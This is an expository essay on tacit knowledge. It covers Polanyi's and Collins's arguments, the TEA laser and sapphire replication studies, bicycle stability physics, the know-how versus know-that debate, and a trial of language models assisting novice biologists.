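# Tacit Knowledge in Experts and Machines: What Can Be Grasped but Not Stated

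## What it means to state, to grasp and to check

Tacit knowledge is knowledge that shows in what someone or something does, but that they do not or cannot put into words. Explicit knowledge is already in words, symbols or diagrams that another person can use. Michael Polanyi, a Hungarian-British chemist who turned to philosophy, made the contrast famous. In *The Logic of Tacit Inference* (1966), he pointed out that people can recognise a face they know among a thousand others, or a million, but usually cannot tell how they do it. His book of the same year, *The Tacit Dimension* (1966), starts from the fact that "we can know more than we can tell". The phrase became the slogan of the subject, and Polanyi supported it with a theory of how people rely on clues they are not attending to.

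Faces are a useful example because people have tried hard to overcome the difficulty of describing them. Polanyi (1962) observed in *Tacit Knowing* that any description of a person will fit millions of others, yet an acquaintance can tell that person from all of them at a glance. The British police of his day gave witnesses a file of 550 slides of eyes, lips, chins and other features from which to assemble a likeness, but even that served only as one clue among others. More slides would probably not have helped much. According to an article in The Psychologist (2008), people are bad at describing and selecting single features because they take in a face more or less as a whole, and a feature looks different when the features around it change.

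It may still be possible to say how people recognise faces. In *Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire*, the sociologist Harry Collins (2001), who spent years among physicists, defines tacit knowledge as things that scientists can pass on by personal contact but that "cannot be, or have not been, set out" in formulae, diagrams or verbal instructions. This definition includes knowledge that nobody has written down yet, which may need only a patient interviewer. It also includes knowledge that nobody can write down, which needs another kind of help or has to stay with the people who have it.

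### From a feeling in the thumb to an exact definition

A cook presses her thumb into a ball of risen dough and knows that it is ready for the oven. This is an intuition, a judgement that comes without steps the person can report. Intuition in this sense is ordinary, and it can be wrong. Polanyi called the scientific kind "a work-a-day skill for scientific guessing with a chance of guessing right". *Personal or collective knowledge* (2013) defines intuitions more harshly, as things we feel we know but cannot justify. The cook does not quite fit that definition, because she can justify her confidence by pointing to twenty years of good bread.

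An apprentice asks the baker how she knows. She presses the dough again and answers that the dent should come back, but slowly. She has now articulated, or put into words, something she had known only in practice. Her answer still depends on her being there to demonstrate, because if the apprentice asks how slowly, she will press the dough and say "like that".

Codification goes further, because it has to work in her absence. She writes a card for the weekend staff: press a thumb in to the first joint and count to three; if the dent has vanished, wait; if it has half filled, bake; if it has not moved, you are too late. A stranger can follow the card, but it contains only what she thought to write. If her kitchen is always warm, she may never have noticed that the warmth matters. Much knowledge falls between what nobody can put into words and what somebody has fully written down. Cowan, David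 and Foray (2000) thought their fellow economists had been using "tacit" and "codified" too loosely, so they wrote a sceptical guide to this middle range, *The Explicit Economics of Knowledge Codification and Tacitness*.

Formalisation replaces the informal idea with an exact definition from which people can prove results. Let $d_0$ be the depth of the dent when the thumb leaves the dough, and $d(t)$ its depth $t$ seconds later. Call a dough ready if and only if

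$$\tfrac14 \le \frac{d(3)}{d_0} \le \tfrac12 .$$

(The numbers are invented.) Suppose also that dents fill exponentially, so that $d(t) = d_0 e^{-t/\tau}$, where $\tau$ varies from dough to dough. Then $d(6)/d_0$ is the square of $d(3)/d_0$. A baker who waits six seconds instead of three, and accepts any ratio from a sixteenth to a quarter, must therefore reach the same verdict on every possible dough. We can prove this without touching any dough, which we could not do with the card or the thumb. The proof does not show whether the doughs that meet the definition are the ones the cook would have picked. Only baking can settle that, and if she keeps rejecting doughs that pass, the definition may well be wrong.

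### Using, explaining and checking

The everyday word "understand" covers several abilities that can occur separately. Using knowledge means getting something done with it. Explaining it means saying how or why it works, and checking it means finding out whether the result or the explanation is right.

Cyclists use knowledge they can't explain. Polanyi noted that a cyclist may have no idea how he keeps his balance, or an entirely wrong idea, and still go on cycling. The cyclist has checked only that he stays upright.

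The reverse case is a physics student who has never sat on a bicycle. She can work out that a bicycle leaning at a small angle $a$ (in radians) topples with an acceleration of roughly $ga$, where $g$ is the acceleration due to gravity, and that steering into a curve of radius $r$ at speed $v$ supplies $v^2/r$ to counter it. The two balance when

$$r = \frac{v^2}{g\,a},$$

so that at five metres a second and a lean of about six degrees she should follow a curve of some 25 metres' radius. This is a decent explanation, if a simplified one. She will still fall off. Polanyi gave the same rule, without the constant, and called such knowledge "ineffectual, unless known tacitly".

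A person can check something without being able to state or grasp the knowledge behind it. If a stranger announces that 8,051 is 83 times 97, anyone can confirm it by multiplying, without having a method for finding factors or knowing how the stranger found these. Likewise, a customer who cannot bake or say what makes dough rise can count how many of the cook's last hundred loaves came out flat. That checks the cook's record but not the cook's reasons, since a cook with an excellent record might still believe that thunder spoils dough. A checkable explanation is one whose steps a person can test without relying on the authority of whoever gave it. The rule about the dent qualifies because anyone can try it with a thumb. Formal proof is the extreme case, because every step must follow from stated rules.

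A dispute in physics shows how far apart stating, grasping and checking can be. For about twenty years Vladimir Braginsky's team at Moscow State University reported that sapphire crystals had a very high Q, up to 400 million at room temperature. Q measures how slowly an object stops ringing after a blow. The team could do the measurement and had described the method in a book, which appeared in English in 1985, but Western laboratories tried to repeat it and failed until the summer of 1999. Physicists from Glasgow spent a week in Moscow in 1998, and a Moscow colleague then spent a week in Glasgow, but neither visit produced a high reading. Collins, who studied the episode, found that the visits still convinced the Glasgow group, because they had seen how carefully the Russians worked. They believed the result well before they could check it, and without that trust they might have given up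 during the months of further failure.

The phrase "making knowledge explicit" can also mislead, because it has several meanings. *Tacit Knowledge and Its Antonyms* identifies several that Collins allowed in a later book, including giving longer instructions, building a machine that does the job, and explaining the job scientifically. An oven that detects when dough is ready would fit the second meaning, but an apprentice standing next to it would have learnt nothing.

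### Why people leave things unsaid

Polanyi treated his many examples as cases of one pattern. Preston (2022) argues that this was a mistake, and that Polanyi's theory fits some of the problems better than others. In practice, it helps to ask in each case what prevents the knowledge from being put into words.

| Why it goes unsaid | Example | What helps |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody asked, or the owner kept it secret | How far to pump down the vacuum chamber for a trial run in the sapphire measurement | Asking, or a visit |
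| The owner has no access to the process | A native speaker forms correct sentences without knowing how | Observation and measurement by someone else |
| The knowledge is finer-grained than the available words | How much lard to leave on the thread that holds the crystal | Showing it, or an instrument that puts a number on it |
| The needed concept does not exist yet | Bakers kept leaven alive for centuries before anyone had the idea of a microbe | Research that supplies the concept |
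| Words can state it, but only practice gives the ability | A learner knows a driving manual by heart | Practice |

Some knowledge goes unstated even though it could be put into words, as with the vacuum. The Glasgow group pumped for about two and a half hours before every run, while their visitor from Moscow took half that time and saved the best vacuum for the final measurement. Journal papers tend to leave such details out, and the Glasgow physicists had not known to ask about them. Deliberately kept secrets also belong in this category, as does knowledge that a profession wrote down long ago and no longer looks up. An outsider who has never seen the manual can easily mistake that knowledge for talent.

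Asking experts how they do something is much less useful when they have no access to the process. Elicitation, which draws knowledge out of an expert through methods such as interviews and thinking aloud, can then produce a sincere but false answer. An observer may do better. Polanyi granted that motion studies can identify some of the muscular acts in a skill, but insisted that the performer knew how to carry them out before the study and could not have told anyone what they were. When the Japanese firm Matsushita was developing a home bread machine in 1985, one of its software developers, Ikuko Tanaka, apprenticed herself to the head baker at an Osaka hotel. She eventually noticed that he twisted the dough as he stretched it. The engineers then spent a year getting a prototype to do the same.

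Everybody could see the lard and knew that it mattered, and the book from Moscow recommended pork fat. With too much grease the crystal wobbled, and with too little the thread stuck and slipped, but the experimenters had no words for the amount in between. One of them could look at the band of grease left on a crystal and judge that there was "not quite enough". The group also greased thread behind their own ears, which worked for some people's skin and not for others', so in the laboratory notebook they distinguished "Fred-greased" thread from George's. Collins puts the grease in several of his own categories, and real cases are often mixed like this.

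He also proposed a remedy that doesn't require anyone to describe the skill. Experimenters could report how hard the work was by stating how many months and runs the first success took, and how many runs a new sample takes now. Readers still wouldn't learn how much lard to use, but they would know not to give up after a week.

A missing concept is harder to diagnose, because the person who lacks it feels they have nothing more to say. Bakers who worked before microbes were discovered could tell a lively leaven from a dead one and knew how to feed it, but no interview could have revealed that microbes were involved, because the bakers had no such concept.

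When an ability comes only from practice, better instructions can't provide it. In *An Example of the Good Life*, a review of a book on Polanyi's generation, the historian Steven Shapin remarks that nobody can write instructions for cycling that would let non-cyclists read them, get on and ride off. Polanyi's example is a driving manual, whose words the learner has to match to pedals and levers, and then practise until they can drive without attending to the text.

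### Neural networks and language models

Some machines also do reliably what nobody has put into words. A neural network is a program that turns one list of numbers, such as the brightness of every dot in a photograph, into another, such as a score for each person the photograph might show. It does this through layers of simple units. Each unit multiplies its inputs by numbers known as weights, adds up the products and applies a fixed function to the sum:

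$$\text{output} = f(w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 + \dots + w_nx_n + b).$$

Programmers choose how many units there are and how they connect, but training sets the weights $w$ and the offset $b$. The training procedure runs the network on many examples, measures how far its outputs are from the desired ones, and adjusts each weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error. The network's internal activations are the values that the units between its input and output take when it processes a particular input.

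A language model is a neural network trained to predict the next piece of a text, usually a word or part of a word. It generates whole sentences by adding each prediction to the text and predicting again. Developers generally train it further to answer questions and follow instructions.

No one writes a rule for recognising a face at any stage. Engineers have much better access than the cook's apprentice, since they can copy out every weight and record every activation. But this gives them a complete list of numbers, billions of them in a large model, and not yet an account that a person can follow. A language model can also produce fluent sentences about how it reached an answer, but these may not describe the computation that actually took place, just as the cyclist's theory of balance was wrong.

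## Tacit knowledge: Polanyi's argument and Collins's three kinds

Polanyi thought that every act of knowing, even reading a formula, depends on something the knower is not stating at the time. This claim is much broader than his examples of recognizing faces and riding bicycles suggest, since those could be exceptions in a world where people can state most of what they know. He based the claim on an account of attention.

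### From the palm to the tip of the stick

Someone using a stick to feel her way through the dark for the first time feels it jerk against her palm. With practice, she stops noticing the jerks and feels the tip knocking against a kerb instead, though she still needs the pressure on her hand to feel the kerb. Polanyi described her as attending *from* the jerks *to* the kerb. He called her awareness of the jerks subsidiary and her awareness of the kerb focal, and he held that the kerb is what the jerks mean to her. The same thing happens when a doctor explores a cavity with a probe or a rower feels the blade of the oar tearing the water.

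Subsidiary awareness can be conscious. Polanyi's example was a skier who is intensely aware of controlling every part of his body but could not state the principles by which he balances. He contrasted the skier with volunteers in a laboratory who learnt to silence an unpleasant noise by a muscle twitch too slight for them to feel. The skier and the volunteers all rely on one thing to achieve another, but the skier can notice more of what he relies on.

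He also held that attending to the particulars disrupts the performance. A pianist who concentrates on her fingers can paralyse herself, and a batsman who looks at his bat misses the ball. Similarly, repeating the word "table" twenty times while attending to the lips and tongue turns the word into noise. Polanyi thought this happens because the particulars work as clues only while we attend through them to something else.

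These are everyday examples, not measurements, and Polanyi qualified them. He granted that meaning is rarely lost completely, and that studying the separate movements of a skill can help in training if the learner then recombines them. The examples also concern only what a person can do at one moment. A pianist who cannot watch her fingers during a concert may be able to write out the fingering the next morning.

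### Why a rule needs someone to apply it

In 1966 Polanyi concluded that "all knowledge is either tacit or rooted in tacit knowledge". His reasoning, spread over several works, comes to roughly this:

1. Whenever a person attends to something, she relies on other things to which she is not attending.
2. While she relies on them she cannot also attend to them, so she cannot state them.
3. A sentence, map or formula is useless until someone understands it, and to understand it she must attend from the marks or sounds to what they mean.
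4. To use it, she must also judge which of the things in front of her it applies to, and the sentence, map or formula does not contain that judgement.
5. So whenever anyone uses explicit knowledge, she depends on something that she is not stating.

The argument depends mostly on step 4. Polanyi makes this point in a passage of *Personal Knowledge* quoted in *Tacit knowledge* (Thornton, 2020). He says that every application of a formalism to experience involves an indeterminacy, which the observer has to resolve on "unspecified criteria".

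Even if the criteria are written down, a reader still has to apply them and can get them wrong. The baker's card, for example, has an instruction to press a thumb into the dough and count to three. A new employee may not know how fast to count, so the baker adds that each count lasts one second by the kitchen clock. He may then wonder whether to start counting when the thumb goes in or when it comes out, so she adds a line about that. He could misapply each new line too. If he always needed another rule to apply a rule, he could never begin, so at some point he has to read a line and do the right thing without a further rule.

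Ludwig Wittgenstein, the Austrian-British philosopher, invented a pupil who makes the difficulty vivid. The teacher tells him to keep adding 2. He does well as far as 1000 and then writes 1004, 1008, 1012, and when the teacher objects he replies that he went on in the same way. He has taken the order as most people would take "add 2 up to 1000, 4 up to 2000, 6 up to 3000". The teacher can repeat the examples or offer a new explanation, but he could misread that too. (The British philosopher Gilbert Ryle used a related regress to argue about skilled action.)

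Philosophers disagree about what the regress proves. In his 1985 book *Changing Order*, Collins argued that because people all apply the rule correctly, they must have something beyond the stated rule. He called this tacit knowledge and located it in the community, whose members know when "2, 4, 6, 8" continues with "10, 12, 14, 16" and when it continues with "who do we appreciate?" Thornton objects that Wittgenstein described this picture in order to reject it. Wittgenstein held that a teacher gives the pupil every explanation he could give himself, so the pupil doesn't have to guess at anything the teacher has kept back. The mistake, on this view, is to suppose that there is always a gap between a rule and its correct application, which something mysterious must fill.

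Polanyi's account of teaching depends on a gap between what the teacher knows and what he can say. When someone pointed out that people do teach skills, and so presumably can tell them, he answered that a successful pupil has discovered for himself something the teacher could not tell him. Thornton's reading of Wittgenstein allows for the pupil's effort but gives no reason to think the teacher had further knowledge that he could not put into words.

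### Unstated is not the same as unstatable

Suppose that all five steps are right. They establish that on every occasion of knowing, something goes unstated. It doesn't follow that any particular thing goes unstated on every occasion. Write $U(x,o)$ for "$x$ goes unstated on occasion $o$". Then

$$\forall o\,\exists x\;U(x,o)\quad\text{does not entail}\quad\exists x\,\forall o\;U(x,o).$$

Polanyi's argument leaves open whether any knowledge is permanently beyond words. A person could state each of the things she relies on, one at a time, while relying on others, just as a hospital ward can have somebody awake every night without any one nurse going without sleep. Polanyi needs separate arguments to show that some knowledge can never be stated, and his critics have criticized those arguments.

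Polanyi held that an experienced surgeon's grasp of how the organs lie inside the body would be "ineffable" even if all bodies were identical and someone mapped one of them in a thousand thin slices. He conceded that the slices would fully determine where everything is. Thornton finds this odd. If the maps, together with information about how they fit, determine the whole arrangement, they look like a statement of what the surgeon knows about it. A student would still find it hard to imagine the arrangement in three dimensions, but that difficulty doesn't mean the knowledge is unstated.

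Polanyi also argued from recognition, saying that he could pick out his own mackintosh among twenty others without being able to say how. To generalise from this example, he has to claim that people always recognise a thing by way of something else, and that they are not attending to that something else. Thornton doubts both claims. Someone who recognises a colour may not be relying on any further clue, and Polanyi could find one only by appealing to traces in the brain. The owner of the mackintosh may also be attending closely to how the sleeve meets the shoulder, but lack the tailor's vocabulary to describe it.

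In *Tacit Knowledge* (2013), Thornton and Neil Gascoigne reject both the idea that people can codify all knowledge in terms that make sense in any setting and the idea that some knowledge can't be articulated at all. For them, tacit knowledge is practical knowledge that its owner can articulate completely, but only by demonstrating it in the right place, with instructions like "do *this*, here, now." Thornton gives the example of Polynesian navigators, who could cross two or three hundred miles of open sea in small outrigger canoes, in almost any weather and sometimes when not fully sober, but only in waters they knew. On dry land, they could not explain how they did it.

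This solution narrows the subject. Turner (2014), in *Tacit Knowledge Meets Analytic Kantianism*, complains that it excludes most of Polanyi's examples and redefines terms more than it explains anything. Meek (2013), in a review also titled *Tacit Knowledge*, thinks that Gascoigne and Thornton have Polanyi backwards. On her reading, he was describing the structure of all knowing, not a special set of things that can't be said, and he could readily accept that a driver chatting about philosophy on the way to the airport could teach her passenger to drive if he asked.

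Meek's defence makes Polanyi more plausible, but it gives up the claim most people cite him for. If a driver can state what she relies on as soon as she stops relying on it, the from-to structure does not prevent such knowledge from being written down. The structure does mean that a written account needs a reader who can use it, and readers differ. Turner (2012), in *Making the Tacit Explicit*, suggests that people state an assumption for a particular audience, to repair an inference that audience cannot follow. A child may be unable to use the baker's card even if it is complete for another baker.

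### The bicycle

Cycling is the standard example of knowledge that resists statement, and the physics of it is well enough understood to test the claim. The physics student in the first section used a rule that holds only for small leans. For the exact version, consider a rider and bicycle of combined mass $m$, with their centre of mass a distance $h$ from the ground along the line of the lean. At a lean angle $\theta$, gravity tips them over with a turning effect of $mgh\sin\theta$. If they follow a curve of radius $r$ at speed $v$, then from the rider's point of view there is an opposing effect of $m(v^2/r)h\cos\theta$. The two cancel when

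$$\tan\theta=\frac{v^2}{gr}.$$

The radius does not depend on the mass or height. At a lean of 5°, it is about 29 metres at 5 metres a second and about 117 metres at 10 metres a second, so doubling the speed quadruples the radius.

The formula does not enable a beginner to ride, partly because the steering adjustments are so small. On a bicycle whose wheels touch the ground a metre apart, a 29-metre curve requires the front wheel to turn by about two degrees, and a 117-metre curve by only half a degree. She also has very little time to correct a lean. A mass balanced a metre above the ground, starting at rest with a lean of 1°, reaches 5° in about three-quarters of a second if nobody corrects it. And the formula describes a turn that is already steady, so it does not cover how to enter one. To enter a right-hand turn, a cyclist first steers slightly to the left, which moves the wheels out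 from under her and starts the lean, though many people who do this every day would deny it.

All of these are limits of the rider. In *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge* (2010), Collins imagined someone cycling on an asteroid with almost no gravity, where the bicycle would topple so slowly that she could look up each correction in a manual. On Earth she has to train her reflexes instead. The bicycle example is good evidence that people may be unable to apply a true statement fast enough for it to help them, but it is rather weak evidence that anything about cycling cannot be put into words.

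A riderless bicycle provides a different puzzle. Push one off at a moderate speed and it can roll along upright, steering itself out of small wobbles. Francis Whipple, then a student at Cambridge, published equations for this in 1899. In modern notation, with $\mathbf q$ standing for the pair of lean and steering angles, they have the form

$$\mathbf M\ddot{\mathbf q}+v\,\mathbf C_1\dot{\mathbf q}+\left(g\mathbf K_0+v^2\mathbf K_2\right)\mathbf q=0,$$

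where the matrices depend on the bicycle's shape and on where its mass lies. The bicycle is self-stable at a given speed if every solution dies away. For one standard set of dimensions, which Meijaard, Papadopoulos, Ruina and Schwab analysed in 2007, this happens between about 4.3 and 6.0 metres a second.

The equations did not give a simple reason, and people kept looking for one. A popular candidate was the gyroscopic effect of the spinning front wheel, which makes the wheel steer towards the side the bicycle leans to. David Jones, a British chemist, tested this idea in 1970 by adding a wheel that spun backwards to cancel the effect. He could still ride the bicycle easily. He thought trail mattered more. Trail is the distance by which the front wheel touches the ground behind the steering axis, and it makes the wheel follow like the castor on a shopping trolley.

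In 2011 Kooijman and four colleagues, including all the members of the 2007 team, used the equations to design a small bicycle that tested both explanations. Its counter-rotating wheels cancelled the gyroscopic effect, and its front wheel touched the ground slightly ahead of the steering axis, so it had no positive trail. When they pushed it off and knocked it sideways, it recovered its balance. Neither gyroscopic effect nor trail is necessary for stability, although both can help. Stability depends on how several features combine, including the tilt of the steering axis and the position of the mass at the front.

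So for most of a century engineers had sound equations for self-stability, and anyone could use them to calculate what a particular bicycle would do. The usual explanations in words were overstated. Throughout that time, people rode bicycles without relying on the equations or the explanations.

### Relational, somatic and collective

Collins's 2010 book divides tacit knowledge by what keeps it tacit. Relational tacit knowledge is unstated because of how people relate to one another. They keep secrets, forget to mention things, or don't realise what a newcomer doesn't know. Somebody could state any one piece of it if they made the effort.

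Somatic tacit knowledge, such as how to balance a bicycle, depends on the human body and brain. Collins thinks scientists can in principle make it explicit by working out what the body does, as they have partly done for balance.

Collective tacit knowledge belongs to a society, and a person acquires it by living among the people who have it. Knowing how to balance does not tell a cyclist when a driver's glance means "go ahead", or how assertively to ride in Amsterdam as opposed to Beijing. The rules of a living language are similar, since they shift as people use them. Collins says that nobody knows how to make this kind explicit and that he cannot foresee how anyone would, and he regards it as the only really stubborn kind. (He later applied the idea to language models.)

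The division is useful because it replaces one question with three that have different answers, but its foundations are less secure. Collins defined explicit knowledge by whether people can communicate it through "strings", meaning physical patterns such as marks on paper, considered apart from their meaning. *Tacit Knowledge and Its Antonyms* objects that this confuses what a person knows with what her knowledge is about, and that words or signs would be a better test. It is also debatable whether a society can know anything beyond what its members know. And "I cannot foresee how" describes the state of research, which could change.

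### The laser and the sapphire

Long before he drew up this scheme, Collins had studied physicists trying to copy each other's equipment. *The TEA Set* (Collins, 1974) followed the spread of a new gas laser, the TEA laser, which a Canadian defence laboratory had first operated in 1968 and announced early in 1970. In the summer of 1971 Collins found seven British laboratories that had built one or were trying to. The laser was convenient to study because success was easy to recognise, since a working model emitted a beam that could make the laboratory wall smoke.

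None of the scientists Collins spoke to had built a working laser from written sources alone, though several had tried. Those who succeeded had visited or telephoned a laboratory that already had one, or taken on someone who had worked there. Even then, many attempts failed after a first visit and needed more visits and calls. One British group built what looked like an exact copy of a working laser, could not get it to run and gave up. Collins adds in his 1985 book, as quoted in an undated online profile headed *Collins*, that nobody succeeded by learning from a "middle man".

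Years later, in Physics Today's *Q&A* (2021), Collins described one thing the failed attempts had been missing. The laser needs a pulse of current so short that an ordinary spark has no time to form. A longer wire has more inductance, or resistance to sudden changes of current, so the wire from a large capacitor to the top electrode had to be short. Visitors saw the capacitor hanging in an elaborate metal frame close to the electrode and built the same. People who had only the circuit diagram naturally stood the heavy capacitor on the bench. A circuit diagram shows what connects to what, but not how long the wires should be.

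A second item was a false belief. One source laboratory passed on equations for the shape of the electrodes, along with the impression that they had to be machined very precisely. A British group found the machining impossible. Two other groups had built working lasers with rougher electrodes: a British one had filed the shapes from templates, and an American one had used lengths of aluminium banister rail. Collins estimated that the groups could have saved about six months and £2,000 by talking to each other. But the universities saw themselves as competitors, and some physicists admitted that they answered visitors' questions truthfully without volunteering anything. A member of the Canadian laboratory said that an article should show you had done the work without ever enabling anyone else to repeat it.

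The study provides strong evidence about how this skill spread, but much weaker evidence about whether people could have written it down. Collins asked each laboratory for the names of others, then checked grant applications, citations and a questionnaire sent to every physics department in the country, and found nobody working in isolation. But once someone understood about the short wire, they could pass it on in one sentence. By the time Collins wrote, a much more detailed article had appeared, with scale drawings and manufacturers' part numbers. An American university was building from it, though it had first phoned the people who wrote the article to ask whether the tolerances were really correct.

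The sapphire study, whose main story the first section told, is a harder case because a failed measurement proved so little. Collins lists Caltech, Stanford, Perth and Glasgow among the places that tried to match Moscow's reading of 400 million, and until the summer of 1999 none of them got above about 50 million. The apparatus measures the losses in the crystal and in everything attached to it:

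$$\frac1{Q_{\text{measured}}}=\frac1{Q_{\text{crystal}}}+\frac1{Q_{\text{everything else}}}.$$

If a crystal with a $Q$ of 400 million hangs from a support that would limit even a perfect crystal to 50 million, the measured $Q$ is about 44 million. A poor support can therefore hide a crystal's quality, but very few honest mistakes can make a poor crystal look excellent. The experimenters also had to wait for each measurement, because a vibration of frequency $f$ takes $Q/\pi f$ seconds to fall to 37 per cent of its starting size. For a crystal ringing at 40,000 cycles a second, this takes 53 minutes at a $Q$ of 400 million and under three minutes at 20 million.

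After the exchange of visits in 1998, the Glasgow group spent three weeks on a crystal that their Moscow colleague had left behind. They tried twenty suspensions and never measured a $Q$ above about 20 million. When they emailed him, he checked his notebooks and replied that the crystal was not as good as he had said. He came back the next summer with another, and in mid-June 1999, after a week's work, they measured a $Q$ of more than 100 million. An American-grown crystal gave a similar result. By September, a member of the Glasgow team had repeated the measurement at Stanford with no Russian present, and an Australian group had briefly mentioned succeeding with a tungsten wire.

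Most of what the Glasgow group learnt from Moscow was ordinary. They replaced their steel piano wire with fine Chinese silk thread. They shortened the suspension, which made the thread less likely to vibrate in step with the crystal and drain its energy. They learnt to make repeated tiny adjustments to the clamp. Above all, they learnt what they called patience. They would once have accepted a figure after a morning of consistent readings, but their visitor would spend days varying one thing after another before he believed it.

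Collins sorted the knowledge that passed between the groups into four kinds: things the Russians had left out, things neither side knew to ask about, things that had to be shown, and things whose importance nobody had recognised. He also allowed for a fifth kind, abilities that no one understands, but found that none of these passed between the groups, because both groups already shared the language of physics. In his later scheme the first four kinds all count as relational, so his two best-known studies are mainly evidence for tacit knowledge that somebody could have stated.

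A sociologist can only list what somebody eventually put into words, so this reading would miss any bodily skill that went unnoticed. Collins and Evans, in *Tacit Knowledge, Replication, Expertise, and Democracy*, do treat the somatic skill of building and handling equipment as crucial in scientific disputes. Judging how much grease was enough may have been partly a somatic skill. Repeating experiments can also reveal such skill. *Replication after Collins*, an ethnography of replication projects in psychology, reports that these projects make researchers reflect on what counts as the same experiment and on the role of skill and experience.

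### Beginners at the bench with a language model

The TEA laser physicists could not ask questions of the articles they read. A language model can answer questions, so it might supply some of what a visit supplied. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* with 153 people who had little or no laboratory experience. They randomly assigned 76 people to use the internet alone and 77 to use the internet plus leading language models of the day. Everyone then had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025 to attempt a series of biology tasks alone, with no protocol and no human guidance.

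The team's preregistered main outcome was how many people completed a core sequence of three tasks. Four of the 77 people with language models completed it (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%). The ratio of the two rates is 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62.

With only nine completions between the two groups, this result rules out very little. The data are compatible with language models reducing the success rate to a quarter of the internet group's, or raising it to two and a half times that rate. The internet group had five completions, so the other group would have needed about 13 to show a statistically significant benefit. Even if the models doubled the success rate, a trial of this size would miss the effect more than half the time. The trial does make a very large effect unlikely, such as an increase from one beginner in fifteen succeeding to one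 in three.

The models look slightly better when partial progress is counted. People who had them were ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the team monitored and did better on four of the five individual tasks, although none of the differences in task success was significant when the team counted all participants. Hong and colleagues later fitted a statistical model to the pooled tasks and estimated the benefit for a typical task at 1.4 times, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it is more useful as a guide for the next trial than as a finding.

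Tacit knowledge is one possible explanation for the low success rates. Almost everyone failed despite having access to most of the world's written instructions, and both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource, above any single language model, which fits the idea that some things have to be shown. But there are other possible explanations. On one of the tasks the models frequently gave wrong information, so some beginners may have failed because they followed wrong instructions. Eight weeks may also have been too short. No group had an experienced person to watch and question, so the trial cannot show how much a teacher would have helped. It also tested models from mid-2025, used by people with four hours' training in them, and stronger models have appeared since.

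## Whether knowing how is a kind of knowing that

Ryle (1945) argued in *Knowing How and Knowing That* that knowing how to do something is different from knowing that something is so. He imagined a clever chess player who tells a stupid opponent every rule, maxim and trick he can think of. The opponent memorises them all and can recite them, but still plays badly. Most philosophers agreed with Ryle for about half a century, until Stanley and Williamson (2001) argued that skill is knowledge of facts. If they are right, an expert who cannot explain her skill would seem to know truths that somebody could write down.

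### Ryle's regress

Ryle was attacking the idea that an action is intelligent only because the person first considers some proposition about how to act. (A proposition is the content of a statement, and can be true or false.) He called people who hold this view intellectualists. His main argument against them, which he repeated in his 1949 book *The Concept of Mind*, runs roughly like this:

1. When a person does something intelligently, she uses her knowledge of how to do it.
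2. Knowing how to do something consists in knowing some proposition. (This is the intellectualist's claim, which Ryle assumes in order to refute it.)
3. To use her knowledge of a proposition, she must first consider it.
4. Considering a proposition is itself an act, which she can do intelligently or stupidly.
5. So before she can intelligently consider one proposition she must consider another, about how to do that, and before that another, without end.
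6. She can therefore never begin.

Ryle compared this to a world where nobody has any money and everyone hopes to get some by borrowing. The chess player makes step 4 plausible, because even if the right maxim occurs to him at the right moment, he may not see that it fits the position. (Polanyi's regress of rules makes a similar point.)

Most of Ryle's opponents reject step 3. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge How* recounts the standard counterexample, which Carl Ginet gave in 1975. Someone who turns the knob and pushes the door to leave a room is using her knowledge that this will open it, but she need not say so to herself. Stanley and Williamson added that step 1 holds only for things people do on purpose. A clown who tumbles on purpose uses his knowledge of how to tumble, but a clumsy person who trips does not. If a driver can notice that the light is red without setting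 out to think about it, then considering a proposition need not require any further knowing how, and the series stops.

Noë (2005), in *Against intellectualism*, suggested that the driver might be considering the proposition intentionally but unconsciously. There seems to be little reason to believe this of every fact that people act on. A better defence of Ryle is that using a fact, even without considering it, requires knowing how to use it. Stanley replies that Ryle's own view would then face the same problem, since using one's knowing how would also require knowing how to use it. An intellectualist may say that people simply act on a fact if Ryle may say that they simply exercise a skill.

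This seems a fair reply. The regress refutes the view that skilled people consult an inner manual before each move, but leaves open the view that facts can guide action without being consulted. Ryle may not have been aiming at the second view. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Gilbert Ryle* objects that recent writers beg the question against him by framing the dispute in terms of mental states of grasping propositions.

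Ryle held that it is always possible in principle to state why a skilled person tends to succeed, and he gave the example of Mrs Beeton, the Victorian cookery writer, who extracted principles from what good cooks do. But he thought that such principles come after the skill ("Rules, like birds, must live before they can be stuffed") and are useful mainly to learners. He also thought that giving good advice takes the further abilities to abstract, to express and to impress. When he wrote that experts "cannot tell us what they know", he probably meant that telling people how to do something does not give them the skill, since someone can recite a recipe that describes exactly how good chefs cook without becoming a chef.

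### Knowing that this is a way to do it

Stanley and Williamson (2001), in *Knowing How*, argued that knowing how is simply a species of knowing that. They started from grammar. Someone who knows where her piano is knows a fact that answers the question "where is it?", and someone who knows what to do in a fire knows a fact that answers "what should I do?". By the same pattern, someone who knows how to ride a bicycle knows a fact that answers the question "how could I ride one?". One answer is enough, just as a person who has a single recipe for pasta knows how to make pasta. Their definition comes to this:

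$$S\text{ knows how to }\varphi\iff\text{for some way }w,\ S\text{ knows that }w\text{ is a way for }S\text{ to }\varphi,$$

with the further condition that $S$ grasps this fact "under a practical mode of presentation".

The argument from grammar is stronger in English than in some other languages. The Italian sentence *Mario sa nuotare* literally means "Mario knows to swim", with no word for "how" and so no visible question. Russian has a separate verb for this kind of knowing, *umetj*, which never takes a question or a that-clause. Intellectualists answer that if these sentences are true in exactly the same cases as their English translations, an account of the English sentences covers them too. Their critics say that the sentences and their translations are sometimes true in different cases, because a Russian can say without contradiction that John knows how to play the piano but does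 not *umetj* to play it. Intellectualists take this to mean that John knows how one plays the piano, but not how he himself could play it.

The extra condition about a practical mode of presentation is there because someone can know the relevant fact about an activity without knowing how to do it. Suppose a swimming teacher points at someone doing the crawl and tells a beginner, "That is a way in which you could swim too." This is true, and the beginner believes her. He then knows, of a certain way of swimming, that it is a way for him to swim, but he still does not know how to swim.

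A mode of presentation is a way of thinking about something. A man who sees himself in a shop mirror may believe that *that man's* trousers are on fire without believing that *his own* are. In one sense the two beliefs concern the same fact, but he will look for water to save himself only if he has the second. Stanley and Williamson think that the beginner and the swimmer differ in much the same way: both know the same fact about the crawl, but only the swimmer grasps it practically.

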